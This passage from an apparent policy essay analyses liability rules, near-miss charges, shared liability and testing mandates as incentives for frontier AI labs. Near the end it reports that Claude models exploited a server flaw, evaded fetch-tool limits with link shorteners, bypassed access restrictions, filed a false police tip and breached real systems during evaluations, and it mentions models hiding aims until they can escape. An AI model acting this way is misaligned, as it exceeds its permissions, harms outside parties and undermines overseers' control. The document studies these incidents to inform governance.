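| Strict liability | −0.10 | 2.92 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Negligence, if the court expects labs to wait | −0.10 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 0 |
| Negligence, if the court accepts immediate release | 9.90 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 0 |

If the court expects labs to wait, a lab that waits owes no damages if its model later causes harm, so it gains as much from waiting for the poor test as for the good one. It would run the 10% test and release the model, with $9 billion of expected harm remaining. Under strict liability, it would not release the model.

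The third row is closer to current law, since a court is unlikely to find a lab negligent for not waiting for a test that doesn't exist yet. A lab that followed ordinary industry practice would expect to owe nothing and would release immediately.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A strict rule covering all misuse would make the developer pay, although it had done nothing wrong and the same lessons had helped thousands of honest students. Ramakrishnan thinks that virtually all courts would reject that result, and that the rule would make developers withhold useful abilities. The lab that was charged for the full harm made the same kind of mistake when it waited even though immediate release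 was better for society.

Strict liability could apply only to catastrophes. Courts already impose it on a few abnormally dangerous activities that remain high-risk even when everyone is careful, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list, and they usually don't impose strict liability on a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to apply strict liability to its makers.

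*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, outlines a model bill for state legislatures that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers who publish a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified copies. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's liability.

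These thresholds limit the bill to the accidents a lab is least able to pay for. A lab with $131 billion would face the full cost of harms between $1 billion and $131 billion, but would pay nothing more for harm above $131 billion.

### What current laws add to the cost share

If a catastrophe costs more than a lab owns, the cost share that lawsuits create is:

cost share = chance that the lab has to pay × its assets / total loss

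If victims had a 30% chance of winning a negligence case, a lab with $1 trillion would have a cost share of 0.3 and release now. Strict liability would raise its cost share to 1 and make it wait. For a lab with $100 billion, strict liability would raise the cost share only from 0.03 to 0.1, so the lab would release now under either rule.

California's SB 53 adds almost nothing to the cost share directly. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* compares three state laws on frontier models and puts the most a developer could owe under them for an incident at $1 million to $3 million, which is at most three-millionths of the loss in the running example. SB 53 may also raise the cost share slightly through negligence suits, because it requires large developers to publish safety plans and courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence.

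SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois Senate that OpenAI supported in 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for the largest harms if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published its reports but was merely careless would therefore pay nothing in lawsuits over such harms. Illinois has since joined California and New York in having a frontier safety law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The state laws that IAPP describes rely on reporting duties and small, capped penalties.

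Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a liability shield conditional on following safety rules would weaken a developer's reason to do more than the rules require. A lab that could satisfy the law with its existing tests would have no legal reason to wait for better ones.

### Bills before Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who should pay for harm caused by a rogue agent.

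Several bills would raise the cost share, though none was law by early December 2026. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so the draft would bring a lab close to the first row of the table above, up to the limit of its assets.

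The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would raise developers' share of the costs more for loss of control than for misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user asked. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

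Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would keep a standard closer to negligence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to risk prison, which still deters them when their company has run out of money. The bill would raise the share of hacking's costs that developers bear but do little about other dangers.

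Two other proposals would treat AI systems as products nationwide. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, includes claims for defective design, but victims would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). That could be impossible if the safest choice was to release nothing. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would drop this requirement when a design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Stone (2026), *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. This comes closer to treating the release itself as the mistake.

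Fines could make breaking safety rules more expensive without a victim having to sue. IAPP reports that a House draft of June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A lab that released a model ten weeks early by skipping a required test would owe up to $70 million, while the delay would cost it $1.98 billion in the running example. The fine would have to cover about 28 violations at once to make waiting worthwhile on its own.

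### Two directives in Europe

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after failing to get agreement. Victims who sue for negligence in European courts still have to prove fault and causation under national rules, so developers pay a smaller share of the cost of harm than they would have under the directive.

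The EU's revised Product Liability Directive increases AI developers' liability for harm. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury and some property damage from a defective product, even if no one was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

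The directive still has gaps that affect the incentive to delay release. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defense. A lab that released a model before a good interpretability test existed could argue that nobody could have found the fault, an argument it would lose by waiting for the test. The defense is weaker if the lab still controls the model through an online service, because scientific knowledge from after the release then counts too.

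### Weil's charge for near misses

Even the strictest of these laws can't make a lab pay more than its assets. Weil proposes making the lab pay earlier, when one of its models causes a near miss, a smaller harm that shows a risk of catastrophe and that the lab can pay for. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the harm done, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

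To give the lab the right incentive, the punitive damages for all the accidents that might happen, each multiplied by its probability, should add up to the expected harm that no court could ever collect. Weil also wants to put more of the charge on accidents whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely too. One formula that meets both conditions is:

punitive damages for an accident = U × (C × E) / sum of (P × C × E) over all possible accidents

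U is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, C is the ordinary compensation for the accident, and P is the probability of the accident. E, which Weil calls elasticity, measures how much the cheapest ways of preventing that accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose U is $9 billion and only two accidents are possible, each with a 10% chance and $1 billion of damage. In one, an agent escapes from a test environment and shuts down another company's computers. Better containment would also help against a model trying to escape human control, so E is 0.8. In the other, a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and E is 0.2. The formula sets punitive damages at $72 billion for the escape and $18 billion for the medical advice. Multiplied by their 10% chances, these add up to $9 billion.

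With only one kind of near miss, the formula reduces to:

punitive damages = uncollected expected harm / chance of a near miss

In the running example, the lab has $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so $900 billion would go unpaid. The $9 billion is 1% of that. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the charge has to be $90 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Charge needed | Can a lab with $100 billion pay? |
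|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $45 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $90 billion | Yes |
| 9% | $100 billion | Just |
| 5% | $180 billion | No |
| 1% | $900 billion | No |

A lab facing the $90 billion charge makes the same decision as one that could pay for the whole catastrophe. If it releases now, it expects to lose $1 billion to a catastrophe and $9 billion to the charge, so releasing is worth −$0.1 billion. If the new test catches half of the models that would cause either kind of harm, waiting is worth $2.92 billion, so the lab waits. Both values are the same as for a lab with a cost share of 1. If the test prevented no near misses, waiting would be worth −$1.58 billion and the lab would shelve the model.

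The charge works best on a lab that has not yet paid it. After paying $90 billion, the lab would have $10 billion left, so its cost share for the next model would be 0.01.

### Objections to the near-miss charge

The table shows that if near misses are rarer than about 9%, the required charge is more than the lab owns, and the method no longer works fully. Near misses could be that rare with a model that hid its aims until it could escape. Weil concedes that the approach would not work well if near misses were rare, or if lab leaders expected them to be, and would add compulsory insurance for those cases so that an insurer's judgment also counts.

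A lab may also prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger alone. Suppose the lab in the example could spend $1 billion on filters that stop every near miss but do nothing about a catastrophe. It would avoid the $9 billion expected charge, so immediate release would be worth $7.9 billion and the lab would release. Weil recognizes this risk and intends the elasticity term, E, to reduce it. If the cheapest way to prevent an accident does nothing about the catastrophe, E is zero and the accident carries no extra charge. This keeps the court from rewarding filters that do not reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it also means the lab faces no extra charge for near misses, so the $9 billion still goes uncollected.

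A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, an estimate of 0.1% instead of 1% would make the charge $9 billion, and an estimate of 5% would make it $450 billion. Jurors should estimate the risk as it stood when the lab decided to release, but they would be doing so after an accident had frightened them. Weil hopes technical safety researchers can help, for instance by studying which small failures share causes with large ones. Such research might give a court better values for E than for the chance of extinction, on which experts differ widely.

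US courts could also find the charge unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary compensation will rarely satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. A $90 billion charge for a $1 billion accident is 90 times the compensation. If Hugging Face could prove $10 million of damage from the 2026 breach, a limit of nine times would allow $90 million, a thousandth of the charge in the example. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, while Weil would charge for harm that never happened.

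Weil accepts that the proposal does not fit current law, since courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on unrealized risks. Judges could change this, on the ground that punitive damages exist partly to deter conduct that ordinary compensation deters too little, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely. Judges can announce a rule only after an accident has reached court, while a statute would warn labs in advance. That would address the Supreme Court's concern about fair warning, but not the objection to the size of the awards.

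### Making the other labs pay

Another way to deal with a lab's limited assets is to collect from its competitors. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, once a lab had paid all it could for a catastrophe, the other frontier labs would have to pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the state associations that make solvent insurance companies pay the claims of failed ones. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

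Suppose five labs have $100 billion each, and a rule makes all of them liable for a catastrophe that any one of them causes. The victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would receive $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The lab that caused it would still lose only $100 billion, so left to itself it would still release now. The rule could delay release only through pressure from the other four labs.

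Those four would have a reason to apply it. Each would face an expected bill of $1 billion if the lab released now and $0.5 billion if it waited, so the delay would save them $2 billion in total and cost the lab $1.48 billion. The four could pay the lab to wait, and all five would be better off. Friedman expects this common interest to lead labs to agree on safety practices and audits, monitor each other, and share alignment tools, which are otherwise hard to profit from because rivals can copy them. Labs understand each other's technology better than a regulator does.

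Free-riding could prevent the deal. No lab would pay $1.48 billion alone to save $0.5 billion, and if three of them paid, the fourth would benefit without paying. Friedman's measure of riskiness also does little to reward caution, because a lab that spends six months testing a model uses at least as much computing power as one that skips the tests, and its model is just as large.

Competition creates a more serious problem. If each of the five labs would lose its whole $100 billion whichever of them caused the catastrophe, the loss would no longer fall only on the lab responsible. In Tan's model of a race, a loss that falls equally on leader and follower doesn't affect the decision to go first. Ordinary liability of $100 billion would raise the smallest prize that justifies going first from $1.01 billion to $2.02 billion, but this version of shared liability would bring it back to $1.01 billion.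 It would also give a lab that thought itself safer than its rivals an extra reason to release before them. Capping what the innocent labs pay would restore some of the difference between their losses and the responsible lab's, but victims would receive less.

Friedman discusses moral hazard at length, the danger that a lab will take less care because others will pay. Making the lab exhaust its own assets first would limit this, and Friedman argues that rivals worried about a reckless lab would monitor it more closely. But Friedman considers rescuing a lab before it fails, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough. A rescue would make the lab less careful unless it had to repay the money.

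Cooperation could also turn into collusion. If five labs agree to postpone their next models, they can all sell the current ones for longer, and outsiders may struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Politicians may not accept one. MeriTalk reports that Hawley rejected the idea at a Senate hearing in September 2026, saying "No to them colluding any further".

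The pool of money would also be small compared with the harm from the worst disasters. Weil estimates that making several companies pay for the same harm would raise the largest harm that victims could collect for by a factor of less than ten. Friedman notes that labs have little reason to fear having to pay a rival's unpaid damages if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

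Weil wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance because it makes the people who know most about a model pay for their own mistakes. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give it a smaller role. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, relying on tort law until lawmakers act and using it to support the rules afterward.

They see advantages in lawsuits. A court can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and an industry would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than one regulator. Lawsuits and regulation also help each other, since a safety rule gives victims a definite standard that they can show a lab violated.

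But lawsuits can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and a lab may release several new models in that time. The parties settle most claims before a court decides anything. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it would be unfair or bad for society, which further reduces the share of the cost that the lab pays for the biggest disasters.

If five labs face the same liability, the one that most underestimates the danger will also be the first to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. A regulator could make every lab run the same test, however dangerous the lab thinks its model is. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage labs from investigating and disclosing dangers, and calls for rules that let the government or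 neutral experts check the labs' work.

The weakness of the regulatory approach is that the government must decide which tests to require and how long to wait for them. In the running example, it would need to know that the new test catches 50% of dangerous models rather than 10%. Weil's approach leaves that estimate to the lab. The case for liability is therefore strongest when labs are much better informed than regulators and can pay for most of the harm. In the largest catastrophes, labs may be better informed but cannot pay for most of the damage.

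### Whether labs already fear disaster enough

Other critics think liability would hardly change labs' behavior, because a disaster would already be terrible for business. They argue that a company such as Microsoft or Meta would do almost anything to avoid causing $1 billion of harm, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

If a $1 billion accident caused a scandal that cut the value of a $2 trillion lab by 1%, its owners would lose $20 billion, twenty times the damages. Having to pay the damages as well would add little to their incentive to prevent the accident.

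The argument is weaker for larger disasters. Suppose the lab would lose $200 billion, or 10% of its value, in a catastrophe for which nobody could sue it. That loss is about half of what would make it wait for the test in the running example. If victims could claim $1 trillion in damages, the lab would probably go bankrupt and its owners would lose the whole $2 trillion.

Lawsuits can also reveal what went wrong, because courts can force a company to hand over documents and messages. These may show that it ignored a warning or that a cheap precaution would have worked. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. Without a legal claim, outsiders would have to rely largely on a lab's own account of its accident.

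## Disagreement about the risk and reasons not to look

A charge for causing a catastrophe affects a lab's decision only through the lab's own estimate of the risk. In the running example, a lab that would be charged the full $1 trillion waits for the test if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but releases immediately if it thinks the chance is below about 0.4%. If the regulator's estimate is 1% and the lab's is 0.2%, the lab values immediate release at $7.98 billion and waiting at $6.98 billion, so it releases. That release is worth −$0.1 billion by the regulator's estimate.

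A larger charge could make up for the lab's optimism. A charge of about $2 trillion would make the lab wait if it estimated the risk at 0.2%, and a charge of about $8 trillion would do so if it estimated the risk at 0.05%. No charge would make a lab wait if it thought a catastrophe was impossible.

Even the most eminent researchers often disagree this much. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have also won the Turing Award, called such fears overblown. The three economists modeled what a regulator should do when a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society.

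### When the developer and the regulator agree

The model has one developer with one AI system and two periods. In the first period the developer can sell the system to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of customers. The trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and a larger trial is more likely to do so. In the second period the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the system. Customers pay as much as the system is worth to them, so the developer collects the whole benefit.

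Each additional customer adds a small expected harm, h, to the developer and to each of N other people. The developer counts only its own loss of h, while society loses (N + 1) × h. With no charge for the harm to others, the developer sells systems that do far more harm than good.

Now suppose the government waits to see how much harm occurs and makes the developer pay for all of it. In each period, the developer's expected gain is then:

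developer's gain = society's gain + customers × (N + 1) × (regulator's h − developer's h)

If the developer and the regulator agree about h, the last term is zero and the developer gains exactly what society gains. The developer will therefore choose the right size of trial and withdraw the system when it should, without anyone approving its decisions.

If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, the last term is positive, and the developer sells systems that the regulator would stop. The running example has a similar term. The lab's estimate of the risk is 0.8 percentage points below the regulator's, and a catastrophe would destroy $1.01 trillion, including the lab's profit. Multiplying the two gives $8.08 billion, the whole difference between the lab's $7.98 billion and the regulator's −$0.1 billion.

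### Charging before the harm

The regulator could instead charge a tax on release based on its own estimate of the risk, whether or not harm follows. In the running example, a tax of $10 billion would leave the optimistic lab expecting to lose $0.02 billion by releasing now. This removes much of the problem, because the lab would owe the tax even if it didn't believe in the danger.

But the lab still underestimates the harm to itself. If $50 billion of the $1 trillion loss fell on the lab, it would expect to lose $0.1 billion, while the regulator would expect it to lose $0.5 billion. The correct tax is $9.5 billion for the harm to others plus $0.4 billion for the loss that the lab overlooks. The regulator can't calculate the $0.4 billion without knowing what the lab really believes, and the lab can avoid that part of the tax by claiming to believe that the risk is 1%.

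Optimism also distorts the size of the trial. A developer that expects good results expects more profit from learning them, so it wants to recruit more customers. If doubling the size of a small trial makes it about 1.4 times as likely to reveal the danger, a developer that expects 1.5 times as much benefit from the results will run a trial 2.25 times as large, exposing more people to a system that might be harmful. To correct this, the regulator would again need to know the developer's beliefs.

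In the model, a tax that is the same for every developer can still lead to the right final release decision, because the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a system that turns out to be harmful. Such a tax cannot make each trial the right size, so the regulator has to settle for one that works on average. The case against advance taxes is therefore weaker than the case against relying on damages, which can also fail at the final release.

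### A limited trial, then the regulator's decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users instead of prices. If it thinks the expected harm is small, it allows full release. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of trial customers, studies the results, and then either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

The regulator can apply this rule without knowing the developer's beliefs. Every developer that is more optimistic than the regulator wants a bigger trial than the regulator allows, so they all recruit up to the limit. The trial results are public, and the regulator makes the second decision using its own estimate of the risk. The rule also works when developers have limited assets, because it does not depend on collecting money after a disaster. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that broke these limits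 would have the same effect.

Disagreement matters less when the test is cheap. The limited trial described earlier cost the lab 5% of its profit, compared with 20% for a delay. A fully charged lab prefers this trial to immediate release if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 0.11%, so the lab that estimates 0.2% would run it voluntarily. Cheaper tests would therefore persuade some optimistic labs to test when no realistic charge could.

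Earlier versions of the same paper were more favorable to liability. In November 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that testing or approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even for developers with limited assets. According to another abstract from that year, listed by Northwestern University's business school as Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the combination achieved the best outcome. The 2026 version focuses on disagreement and recommends testing and approval without liability. The change shows how much the case for liability depends on whether labs and regulators agree about the risk.

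### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that a system withdrawn in the second period does no further harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not of published weights, a weapon that a user has already designed or a system that has escaped human control. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an account of the earlier version, noted that even withdrawing ChatGPT would do little, because so many open-source programs already used the same technique.

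If nobody can reverse a release, the best rule in the model is to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and ban the rest. In the running example, if the release brings society $30 billion, the regulator should allow it when the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.9%. The decision then depends on one estimate of a risk that nobody has measured. In the model, the only way to learn about harm is to let customers use the system. But an interpretability test could reveal some dangers before any customers use it, so a regulator could order a lab to wait for such a test even when release is irreversible.

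Harm in the model also grows in proportion to the number of customers, so a small trial is fairly safe. Like the lab's limited trial, this assumption fits misuse better than loss of control.

The "best outcome" here means best by the regulator's estimate, so if the regulator is wrong, the rule carries out the wrong decision. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does better when developers know much more than regulators, the two groups largely agree, and courts can measure the harm.

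They also assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. This may not hold for AI, since some lab leaders put the chance of disaster higher than many officials would. A pessimistic lab might run a smaller trial than the regulator wants, and a cap on the number of customers would not prevent that. But those leaders are talking about AI in general and can still be optimistic about their own company's next model.

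### The most optimistic lab releases first

When several labs could release similar models, the most optimistic goes first, a pattern van der Merwe and colleagues compared to the winner's curse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, and each judges the action with some error, it will happen whenever one of them is optimistic enough. Larger groups are more likely to include such a person, even if everyone means well.

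Suppose several labs have models that each have a true 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every lab would pay the full $1 trillion, and every lab releases now if its own estimate of the risk is below 0.4%. If the estimates scatter around the true risk, with about two-thirds within a factor of three of it, each lab has about a 20% chance of estimating below 0.4% and releasing.

| Number of labs | Chance that at least one releases now |
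|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The charge would have to rise to about $2.6 trillion to bring the chance for five labs back down to 20%. This result does not require a race, because no lab in the example gains by being first. In a race, the first release would also push the more cautious labs to hurry.

The calculation assumes that labs make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same tests and research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and five labs will behave more like one. That makes an early release less likely, but a lab also learns less from seeing its rivals hold back.

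Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should act as the group would. A lab that alone thinks release is safe should treat the others' caution as evidence that it has made a mistake. If five labs estimated the risk at 0.2%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.5% and 2.2%, and agreed to use the middle figure, they would all wait. But a lab might exaggerate its estimate to hold its rivals back, and labs that meet to discuss release dates could break antitrust law. A regulator that used one estimate for all the labs would avoid both problems, and so would an insurer that set their premiums.

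The curse also applies to vetoes. If any lab or government agency could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and society could lose good models because one official overestimated the danger.

### When knowledge costs money

The labs discussed so far make honest mistakes about the risk. But a lab may also have a financial reason to avoid finding out how dangerous its model is, if its liability depends on what it knew.

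Suppose a lab can run an interpretability test at no cost and with no delay. The test flags half of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the lab shelves any model it flags. The table shows the value of release, in billions of dollars, with and without the test, for a lab that could pay the full $1 trillion.

| When the lab has to pay | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| After any catastrophe it causes | −0.10 | 3.91 |
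| Only if it released a model that a test had flagged | 9.90 | 8.91 |

The test prevents $5 billion of expected harm under either rule. It is worth about $4 billion to the lab under the first rule but costs the lab $0.99 billion under the second, because the lab has to shelve some safe models and saves nothing on damages.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, finds the same pattern for product safety. Companies that must publish what they learn may choose to learn less, because they can no longer withhold bad findings. This happens when companies have no liability or are liable only for negligence. It does not happen under strict liability, because a company then pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the risk.

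Negligence law partly closes this gap because courts also ask what a company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers had to keep up with scientific knowledge and test their products. But while testing tools are still unreliable, a victim of an AI model would struggle to prove that a particular test would have caught the danger. A jury would find it far easier to understand an internal message reporting that a test had flagged the model.

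A lab can avoid a record of alarming test results without skipping testing altogether. Staff can discuss the results without writing them down, or the company's lawyers can commission the work so that it stays confidential. The lab can also choose tests that its model is likely to pass. Since models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, a lab could get a reassuring result just by leaving an unrealistic test unchanged.

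### Companies that preferred not to know

Other industries offer many examples, including tobacco. In the early 1980s, the Philip Morris scientist Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a sign that it was addictive. The company blocked publication and closed the laboratory in 1984. In 1994, DeNoble told Congress that managers had worried about how the research would look in lawsuits. The industry's documents eventually became public, and in 1998 the main cigarette companies agreed to pay American states about $206 billion over 25 years. Concealment delayed these payments for a long time but did not prevent them.

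General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. GM's compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the fault. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to.

The opioid distributor McKesson was legally required to detect and report suspicious orders for painkillers. The US Justice Department said in 2017 that the company had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado over five years and reported only 16 as suspicious. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue of almost $200 billion.

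Companies sometimes avoid knowing quite ordinary things. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes an incident from its writer's 1977 internship at Bell Labs, when a colleague worked out how to count the money that callers had put into pay phones for calls that did not go through. The group's manager immediately said that the conversation had never happened. State regulators might have made the phone companies hand over the money if they had learned that anyone could count it.

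Cybersecurity is the closest parallel, because a company that investigates a break-in creates evidence for the customers who sue over it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people in the field. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, or not to put recommendations in writing, for fear that a court would order the company to hand them over. The company's own security staff then had less to learn from.

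In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested whether companies hide the worst attacks. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies kept quiet but others later uncovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for hidden ones. This suggests that the hidden attacks were more serious, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

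These cases show that concealment can last for years, but not how common it is, since most became famous because the concealment was so bad. Nuclear power is another example with catastrophic stakes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's governance of nuclear safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

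### What AI labs have reported

AI labs have published a lot of embarrassing information about their models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. The company called the real-world effects minimal and did not name the organizations, partly at their request.

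Anthropic said that most of these cases were a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

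One of the cases went unnoticed for more than two months. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police had never noticed the tip because their system marked it as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

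The police were warned 81 days after the false tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days. These dates don't suggest that the company hid the incident, but they show that everyone depended on the company to look for it.

A company can miss serious incidents even when it looks for them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some records, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those files revealed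 a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Publishing such findings carries legal risk. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in, although the group said that, to its knowledge, no AI had hacked the group itself. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the legal argument would also cover incidents at other AI companies, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

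Anthropic published its October report ten days after that lawsuit, so fear of being sued has not yet stopped the labs from publishing such reports. But the labs' potential losses are still small. Weil's proposed charge for near misses came to $90 billion per incident in the running example. A lab facing that charge would have a very strong reason not to search 481 million records for incidents that the victims had not noticed.

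### Protecting labs that report problems

One remedy is to promise that disclosure will not be used against the company that makes it. The United States has made a similar promise in aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA will normally escape a fine or suspension, and NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

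Confidential reporting makes it easier for everyone to learn from mistakes, but it deprives victims of evidence. If a lab with $1 trillion had a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit, and confidential reporting cut that to 10%, its expected share of the cost would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Removing names from reports would also do little to hide a lab's identity, because there are only a handful of leading labs.

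A discount for self-reporting can preserve more of the deterrent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) proposed that people who report themselves should pay as much as they would have expected to pay by staying silent. If outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering a near miss that carried a $90 billion charge, a lab that reported it would pay slightly less than $18 billion. The lab would pay slightly less on average by reporting than by staying silent, and its expected charge for causing the incident would be almost as high as it was without the discount.

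However, the discount does not reward a lab for searching. A lab that never searches faces the same $18 billion expected charge and saves the cost of the search. The discount would have to be larger to encourage searching, but that would weaken the incentive to prevent near misses.

### Requiring labs to test

Lawmakers could instead require labs to run particular tests and keep the results. Labs would then be unable to avoid liability by choosing not to know. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's finding, since a duty to disclose discourages testing only when testing is optional.

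The penalty for ignoring the duty has to be large enough to deter companies, as McKesson's case shows. Courts could also treat a company's silence as evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues note that under Europe's abandoned AI Liability Directive, a court would have presumed a company was at fault if it refused to hand over evidence, unless the company could prove otherwise.

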